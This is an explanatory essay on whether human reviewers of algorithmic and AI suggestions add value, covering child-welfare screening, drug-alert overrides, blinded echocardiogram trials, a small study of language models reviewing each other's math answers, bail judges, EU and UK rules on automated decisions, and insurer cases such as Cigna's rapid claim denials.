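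Screeners investigated 66% of the calls marked as mandatory and 57% of those marked by mistake. They therefore rejected the label in 34% of all marked calls and 43% of the wrongly marked ones, a modest difference. The investigations of wrongly marked calls were not all mistakes, because the label reflects only the family's records, and the caller may have described something that justified a visit whatever the records showed.

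The screeners did better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The county then found that more than half of the under-scored families it visited needed its services, compared with 15% of the others it visited. These findings again have the problem of selective labels, because nobody visited the families whose calls the screeners dropped. Still, if the screeners had picked extra calls without good reason, the visits should have found fewer families in need.

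Screeners could have made the same choices without noticing the fault, if they listened to the caller, looked up the family's history and gave the score little weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that the correct records were still available in the county's system, and that the screeners had learned to make these decisions before there was a score. They also point out that the score came with no explanation. A summary of the family's history might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to open the records. The county had no comparison group without these conditions, so it is impossible to say which mattered most. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones, for example 13 instead of 14, so screeners had little reason to react to them.

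Prescribing software in hospitals warns doctors about allergies, dangerous combinations of drugs and doses too high for a patient's kidneys. Doctors override a large share of these alerts. To check whether the overrides were right, researchers take a sample and have clinicians read each patient's chart and judge the override against agreed criteria.

In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied about 157,000 alerts over three years. Doctors overrode 52.6% of them, and reviewers judged 53% of the overrides to be appropriate. That second percentage differed sharply between two kinds of alert.

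| Kind of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Appropriate overrides as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 71% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 9% |

Doctors overrode allergy warnings and kidney-function warnings almost equally often. Most of the allergy warnings they overrode were needless, so the sensible remedy is to fix the software. Most of the kidney-function warnings they overrode should have been followed. Reminding doctors to pay attention would be the right response only for the kidney-function warnings.

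Wrong overrides also seem to do harm. In *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit* (2018), Wong and colleagues examined 2,448 overrides and judged 81.6% of them appropriate. There were 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The inappropriate overrides, fewer than a fifth of the total, therefore accounted for more than half of the actual or potential injuries.

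Chart reviewers will probably mark an override as wrong if the doctor had a good reason but never wrote it down. They also look only at overrides, so they wouldn't find a case where a doctor obeyed a needless allergy warning and prescribed a worse drug.

Studies of prescribing guidelines, which are written rules rather than alerts, have had mixed results. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and others on patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It found that differences between patients didn't justify most departures from the guidelines, and that many physicians' decisions were no better than random. But Finkelstein and others (2022) found that physicians and their close relatives follow guidelines about medicines less often than other people do. They may be careless about their own health, or they may know when a guideline doesn't fit.

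### Hiding who wrote the draft

When reviewers know that an AI made a suggestion, the rejection rate depends partly on their opinion of AI. Two cardiology trials avoided this by concealing the source of measurements from echocardiograms, which are ultrasound scans of the heart. In many hospitals, a sonographer takes the images and drafts the measurements, and a cardiologist corrects and signs them. In these trials, an AI wrote some of the drafts, and the cardiologists did not know which.

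The concealment makes the correction rate a measure of the drafts. By the formula for the rejection rate, if cardiologists catch the same share h of wrong drafts from either source, and needlessly change the same share f of sound ones, then

R₁ − R₂ = (e₁ − e₂)(h − f)

where R₁ and R₂ are the two correction rates, and e₁ and e₂ are the error rates. The source with the lower correction rate has the lower error rate, provided cardiologists change wrong drafts more often than sound ones. Since h − f can't exceed 1, the gap in error rates must be at least as large as the gap in correction rates.

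A 2023 trial in *Nature* examined assessments of the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. According to Cardiovascular Business' *Cardiologists find AI to be more accurate than sonographers at interpreting echocardiograms*, cardiologists reviewed 3,495 scans and corrected 16.8% of the AI's assessments and 27.2% of the sonographers'. If they caught 80% of wrong assessments and needlessly changed 10% of sound ones, the AI's error rate was about 15 percentage points lower than the sonographers'. The European Society of Cardiology's *Artificial intelligence assessment of heart function is superior to sonographer assessment* reports that the cardiologists couldn't tell who had made each assessment when asked to guess.

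Concealing who wrote a draft ensures that cardiologists treat the AI's drafts and the technicians' alike, but not that the errors in them are equally easy to see. The AI's mistakes might look more plausible than a technician's, in which case h would be lower for the AI and its drafts would seem better than they were. An AI trained on cardiologists' old reports might also copy their bad habits, which the cardiologists would see no reason to correct.

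The AI ECHO INSIGHT trial, which reported its results in November 2026, used the same design for a whole report. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI ECHO INSIGHT RCT for Automated Echo Reporting* lists three groups, in which an AI, a sonographer or a cardiologist drafted the report. In each group, a cardiologist then completed the report without knowing the draft's source. The reviewing cardiologists couldn't tell AI drafts from human ones either, according to *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* (Buzby, 2026).

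In *AI may help cardiologists review echocardiogram reports faster*, O'Sullivan (2026) reports that cardiologists made substantial changes to 50.6% of the AI's drafts and 49.7% of the human ones, a difference small enough for the AI to count as no worse in the trial. The rates were this high because each report covered 15 measurements, and changing the severity of a leaking valve by one grade was enough to count as substantial. If each measurement had an independent 4.5% chance of a substantial change, about half of the reports would have been substantially changed.

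The human figure combines drafts by sonographers and by cardiologists. Rigved Tadwalkar, a cardiologist who did not take part in the trial, told O'Sullivan that the AI did about as well as the sonographers but not as well as the cardiologists. It was better at assessing how well the heart pumps and worse at assessing aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. Tadwalkar worries that a patient whose stenosis looks milder than it is may wait too long for a new valve. The overall correction rate counts that error the same as a trivial one.

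The trial also reported that cardiologists took 4.6 minutes to finish an AI draft and 8.5 minutes to write a report without AI. Tadwalkar considers this comparison misleading because cardiologists usually start from a sonographer's draft. Reviewing an AI draft took 274 seconds, eight seconds less than the 282 for a sonographer's draft.

Similar correction rates can wrongly suggest that an AI is no worse than people. If the cardiologists had signed everything without reading it, they would have changed 0% of both kinds of draft, and the AI would have passed. The less carefully reviewers tell good drafts from bad ones, the smaller h − f becomes and the more alike any two sources look. The cardiologists rewrote half of the drafts, so they were clearly reading them. But experienced cardiologists often disagree about the same scan, so some of the changes may have been matters of taste, which also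 make two sources look more alike than they are. Tadwalkar mainly criticizes the trial for having no independent measure of accuracy. The trial's registration does mention a comparison with consensus readings, which would be a better test than one cardiologist's opinion of a draft they have already seen.

### What happens after a rejection

In the studies so far, either a rejection was final or the reviewer corrected the suggestion. When a rejected suggestion goes back to the AI for another attempt, a correct rejection may achieve nothing. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) measured this with language models and 100 competition mathematics problems. All the problems have known numerical answers, so no outcomes are missing. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered all 100 and got 52 right. A reviewing model then accepted or rejected each answer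 with a written critique, and Gemini could revise each rejected answer once. The reviewer was Gemini itself, a medium-sized OpenAI model, or a small Meta model that could solve almost none of the problems.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Correct answers rejected (of 52) | Wrong answers put right | Correct answers made wrong | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52 |
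| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

Gemini caught the largest share of errors, 85%, but its six-point gain in score could be due to chance. OpenAI's model caught 56% of the errors and raised the score by 12 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. It rejected fewer than half as many answers as Gemini, and 27 of its 28 rejections were right. d′, a measure of the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was 1.45 for Gemini and about 2.2 for OpenAI's model.

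Gemini's wrong rejections did less damage than they might have, because it gave the same answer again in 15 of the 18 cases. In the other three, it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. If it had done so in all 18, the final score would have been 43, well below the score with no review. Tanveer warns that a low count of damaged answers can therefore make a poor reviewer look safe. The same could happen in an office where staff resubmit rejected work unchanged, although this experiment involved no people.

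This was a small pilot, so the six-point difference in final score between Gemini and the OpenAI model as reviewers could be due to chance. The difference in wrong rejections is much less likely to be. The OpenAI model may have looked worse at catching errors than it is, because 16 per cent of its reviews were unreadable and Tanveer counted those as acceptances.

Nearly half of the answers in this test were wrong, which makes a reviewer that rejects a lot look better than it would if errors were rare. If only 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong and the models rejected correct and wrong answers at the same rates, Gemini would catch about 43 errors and reject about 329 correct answers. OpenAI's model would catch about 28 errors and reject about 18 correct answers. A person checking each rejection by hand would catch about 15 more errors with Gemini but would also check more than 300 additional correct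 answers.

### Information, feedback and selectivity

The people whose rejections helped usually had relevant information that the machine lacked. The call screeners had the caller's account and the correct records. Angelova and colleagues tested this idea directly for the bail judges by modeling how each group of judges used the facts that the algorithm also had, such as age and past arrests. The better judges and the others used these facts in nearly the same way, and they would have had almost identical results if they had done so consistently. In practice, the better judges did better than the model of their own habits, and the others did worse than the model of theirs. The difference presumably came from the information that only the judges had.

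Extra information thus made decisions worse for most of the judges who had it. The weaker judges were harder on defendants with no telephone number or an address in another state, neither of which predicts misconduct well. They were more lenient than the better judges towards defendants whom court officers had flagged as a threat to others or as having other aggravating factors, which do predict it. In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on race and other demographic facts, while the better judges put more on mental health, addiction and money. The better judges also made more use of conditions such as addiction treatment or supervision, so they often set terms for release rather than simply choosing between release and jail.

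Reviewers may have information the machine lacks, such as a defendant's out-of-state address, but that doesn't always justify rejecting its suggestion. To learn which facts matter, they need to find out how their decisions turned out, and in hiring and bail they seldom do. The hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they hired. A judge may hear that a released defendant committed a crime, but can't find out whether a jailed one would have caused trouble. This problem of selective labels affects reviewers as well as researchers, and it may be why judges did not get better with more years on the bench.

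The feedback that does reach judges can also mislead them. Angelova and colleagues studied how judges' decisions changed after they handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case provided almost no information about the next defendant. Yet the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the following four shifts, with no detectable improvement in misconduct, while the better judges' rate barely changed. Neither the bail study nor the hiring study gave some people better feedback than others, so it is still an inference that better feedback would help. The drug-alert reviews suggest a way to provide it, since a hospital that has judged a sample of overrides can show doctors which ones were wrong.

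Pressure to reject fewer recommendations can lower the rejection rate without improving decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual behavior shortly after the vote. A judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice is easy to blame if the release goes wrong, especially in an election year.

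Recommendations can also protect the people who follow them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that the recommendation changes the consequences a judge may face for a decision. Judges may therefore accept some recommendations for reasons that have little to do with whether they find them convincing.

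Reviewers need to be selective because a rejection helps only if the replacement is better than the machine's answer. OpenAI's reviewing model left 21 wrong answers alone and still achieved more than Gemini, which left seven. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that companies might limit exceptions, especially for managers who make many, but warn that this could demoralise managers and waste the knowledge of those with good judgment. A limit on the number of overrides would not have singled out the weaker bail judges, who overruled the algorithm about as often as the better ones. The court would have to restrict particular judges instead, and the study's estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify the weaker ones.

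## Laws and cases in which a human was supposed to check

Bail judges overrule their algorithm often enough that they are clearly the ones making the decision. When a bank clerk or an insurer's doctor accepts almost everything a computer suggests, it is harder to say who decides. European and British law give people extra rights when no person really took part in a decision about them, so courts and regulators need a way to tell a genuine review from a formality.

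### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A company can still make such decisions in some circumstances, for example with the person's explicit consent, but must then let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

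Under guidelines that European data protection regulators adopted in 2018, a company can't escape these duties by having an employee click "approve" on every decision. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a "token gesture" doesn't count. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the same idea to Uber, which had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber maintained that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their part was more than symbolic, partly because it had not explained their qualifications.

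The EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had turned down a loan applicant with a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people are protected even if they never object.

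The court's main evidence resembles a rejection rate. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court took this from the German court's description of the facts. Nobody had measured it from the bank's records.

If a bank refuses 990 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores, the score probably determines the outcome, but the refusal rate alone doesn't prove it. A loan officer who investigated every file would also refuse 990 if only 10 of the low scores were misleading. To tell the two cases apart, a court would need to know what else the officers looked at and whether they made the 10 exceptions for the right people. It is also unclear whether a careful officer who nearly always agrees with the score "draws strongly" on it.

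The wording of Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed a revision in November 2025, but a later draft from the member states appeared to drop it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026. The final text depends on talks with the European Parliament.

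### The British test

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act allows most automated decisions if the organisation informs the person and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. It sets stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

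The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, advises organisations in its AI guidance to track how often reviewers accept or reject an AI system's output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree with the output and cannot show that they genuinely assessed it, their decisions may count as solely automated.

This is a sensible use of the figure, because a high acceptance rate only prompts a request for other evidence, which a careful reviewer of a good tool can provide by showing their work. The guidance is less helpful with a reviewer who rejects suggestions at random, since a regulator who relied on the rate might never ask about that reviewer.

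### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies design and use "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess credit. Under *Article 14*, a provider must build such a system so that people can effectively oversee it. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stop it, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The provider must also enable them to stay aware that they may over-rely on the system, a tendency the Act calls "automation bias".

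Awareness may not achieve much. In Skitka's cockpit experiments, telling students that they must verify the computer's messages did not measurably reduce their errors.

Article 14 also requires that, when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration and border control. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 9%. If the same lookalikes fool both reviewers, the figure stays at 30%, so a second reviewer reduces wrong confirmations only when the two make different mistakes.

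The organisation that uses a high-risk system has duties too. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority", support them, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or rejection rate. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), it is an unsolved problem to define when oversight is "effective" or to decide when an overseer has recognised their own automation bias.

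These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

### Records that would show a real review

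Many employers would struggle to prove that their reviewers do anything. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says that teams asked about human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. The chart shows who has the job, but not whether they have the time to do it or what happens to them if they disagree with the system.

For each decision, an employer would need a record of who reviewed it, what information was on the screen, how long they had it open, what they decided and, at least for a sample, why. It would also need the reviewers' training records, their workload and any performance targets. These records don't establish that the reviews work, so the employer should also keep estimates of how often reviewers catch errors.

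The automatic logs required by the AI Act may record that someone clicked "accept" without recording whether they opened the file. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short, since a rejected job applicant could bring a claim after the employer has deleted them.

### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

Detailed records can also count against an employer. Many American states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how doctors at Cigna, a large health insurer, reviewed claims. A program called PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna would pay for with that diagnosis. It suggested denying the claims that didn't match, and doctors accepted these suggestions in batches. Over two months in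 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing off 50 took ten seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. They would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each, or roughly a year's work for a dozen or more full-time doctors.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple code-matching tool that did not use AI, and that most of the claims it handled were paid automatically. A denial could leave a patient with the bill, but Cigna said it did not stop anyone from getting care, because the review took place after treatment.

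The timing is much stronger evidence than a rejection rate would be that Cigna's doctors did not read the files. A 99% acceptance rate could mean that 99% of the suggested denials were right, but nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. Cigna's best defence is that the doctors didn't need to read the files, because a mismatch between two codes is a matter of fact. If so, the doctors contributed nothing, and Cigna could have described the process as automatic. Doctors who never opened the files also could not have found any unusual reasons patients had for the test.

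Policyholders sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

### What appeals show about nH Predict

A lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, used a prediction tool to overrule patients' own doctors. Its subsidiary naviHealth used the tool, nH Predict, to estimate how long an elderly patient would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle at 91. His family paid for about a year of care after UnitedHealth stopped covering it.

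UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict to decide coverage. According to the company, the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need, and the company makes coverage decisions under the patient's plan and the government's criteria. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed.

The plaintiffs argue that the tool is wrong about 90% of the time, because about 90% of appealed denials are reversed. They also estimate that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would have tested the other 9,980 denials.

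Broader figures are less extreme, but they also don't show how many unappealed denials would have been reversed. KFF, a health policy research organisation, studied Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of America's public insurance for older people. In 2023 its insurers denied 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those. Known reversals therefore made up 9.6% of all denials. If every denial had been appealed, the share reversed could have been anything from 9.6% to about 98%.

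The true figure is probably well below 82%, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know they can. This is another form of the selective-labels problem.

The reversal of a denial on appeal is not always evidence of a bad tool. The patient's doctor may have sent documents that the first reviewer never had, or the first reviewer may have departed from the tool's estimate. An independent check of a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed, would be far more informative than a count of reversals, provided it also recorded what the tool had predicted in each case.

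The news outlet STAT reported in November 2023 that managers had told naviHealth staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted. For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours, so a target for each patient would leave the reviewer no discretion. If the target applied to the average over many patients, staff could extend one stay by shortening another, but they could not correct a tool whose predictions were generally too short. Either way, a low rejection rate would reflect the company's instructions.

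### The penalty for disagreeing

Doctors may have reasons to accept an AI's suggestion even when nobody sets them a target. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality, then decided whether the radiologist was liable. The researchers randomly varied what they told the jurors about AI.

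In the brain bleed case, about 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and 50% did when an AI had also missed the bleed. When the AI had found it, 72.9% sided with the patient, compared with 78.7% in the chest case (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). The radiologist made the same mistake each time, so disagreeing with the AI raised the share siding with the patient in the brain case by about 17 percentage points compared with having no AI.

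Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew how often the AI's all-clears were wrong. Among those who heard that both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third with this information. This is a little odd, because agreement from an AI that often misses bleeds is weaker support for the radiologist. Perhaps jurors took the error rate as a sign that some bleeds are hard to see.

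A second experiment by the same group, published in March 2026, suggests that the order of work matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who rejected an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. With so few jurors, the true difference could plausibly be about 11 to 33 percentage points. The second reading takes time, and judging first did not protect participants in the heart-sound trial from wrong advice, so this routine may do more to protect a hospital legally than to improve accuracy.

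Whenever the radiologist in these scenarios disagreed with the AI, the AI was right. A radiologist who correctly rejects a false alarm is unlikely to be sued, and the jurors never considered a radiologist who accepted a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for a risky biopsy. The legal risk therefore comes mainly from wrongly rejecting a warning. A cautious radiologist will reject a warning only when almost certain that it is false, and will order more unnecessary scans. The rejection rate would then fall even if neither the AI nor the radiologist had improved.

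Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested treatment decisions instead of diagnoses. They described a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor chose either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one. An AI had recommended one of the two doses, and the doctor had accepted or rejected that recommendation. The 2,808 participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

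| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American public | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

In the study by Tacconelli and colleagues, doctors who gave the same dose got lower ratings if the AI had disagreed with them. This was true in all six comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in four. Among the American public, the difference was 0.42 points for either dose. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that rejecting the AI's advice lowered doctors' ratings only when the advice was to give standard care. But a doctor who rejects that advice also gives unusual treatment, so this comparison combines two reasons for blame. Average ratings stayed above the middle of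 the scale, so participants tended to see even the lowest-rated choice as reasonable.

These are opinions about invented cases, whereas real juries hear days of expert testimony. Doctors who believe the findings may still change how they practice long before any court tests them.

*Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, called for laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products harm patients despite proper use. Depending on its wording, such a law could strengthen doctors' incentive to agree with the AI, because it would protect a doctor who accepted wrong advice, but one who rejected correct advice might still be held liable.

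### Green's argument against oversight rules

A law that requires human review may do harm if reviewers lack time or have reasons to agree. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, because they defer to bad advice and overrule good advice. He also argues that by promising human oversight, an agency can introduce a flawed or controversial algorithm that the public might otherwise have refused. When the algorithm does harm, the frontline worker who failed to stop it takes the blame instead of the officials and vendors who chose it.

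Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm before using it and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it.

People can check some kinds of AI suggestion under some conditions. Child-abuse screeners in Allegheny County partly made up for wrong scores, and law students with an AI assistant did at least as well as the AI alone. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four conditions proposed in an earlier paper by Sterz and others. An overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over their own attention, and the motivation to do the job properly. Cigna's doctors had the power to refuse a batch, but they could not learn enough in 1.2 seconds to know when they should.

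The second step fits the cases better. A doctor's signature helped Cigna present its bulk denials as medical review. Gaube and colleagues, who support human oversight, also warn that poor design can create an illusion of control, leaving people responsible for harm they have no real ability to prevent. The individual does seem to get the blame. Bettelheim cites researchers at Johns Hopkins who found that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. It is harder to show that oversight rules cause agencies to adopt bad systems, because an agency that wants to save money might have bought the same system without the rules.

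### The case for keeping a person

One reason to have a person review decisions is accountability, since a patient can question a doctor about a decision but can't question a program. This works only if the doctor knows why they made the decision. A patient can blame a named reviewer who approved thousands of denials without reading them, but that reviewer probably can't explain the decision. Managers should be accountable for the system they choose, the number of cases they assign each reviewer and any target they set for how often reviewers agree with the system.

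Unusual cases are a stronger reason to have a person check. A program can use only the information it receives, while a person may hear from the patient or caller that the records are wrong. But most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm despite having extra information, so a right to overrule the program in unusual cases helps only if reviewers can recognise those cases.

People also need a way to contest decisions, and a human then has to review only the contested ones. A reviewer considering one disputed denial, with a letter from the patient's doctor, has more time and information than one who must approve thousands. The high reversal rate on appeal in Medicare Advantage suggests that this review often changes the decision, though it came too late for some patients and never happened for those who didn't appeal.

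A token reviewer can even remove this protection. Under the European and British rules, a person subject to an openly automated decision generally has a right to human intervention and to contest the result. If the organisation adds an employee who clicks "approve" and persuades the regulator that the review is real, the person may lose those rights without getting a real review. The organisation would treat people better by admitting that the decision was automatic.
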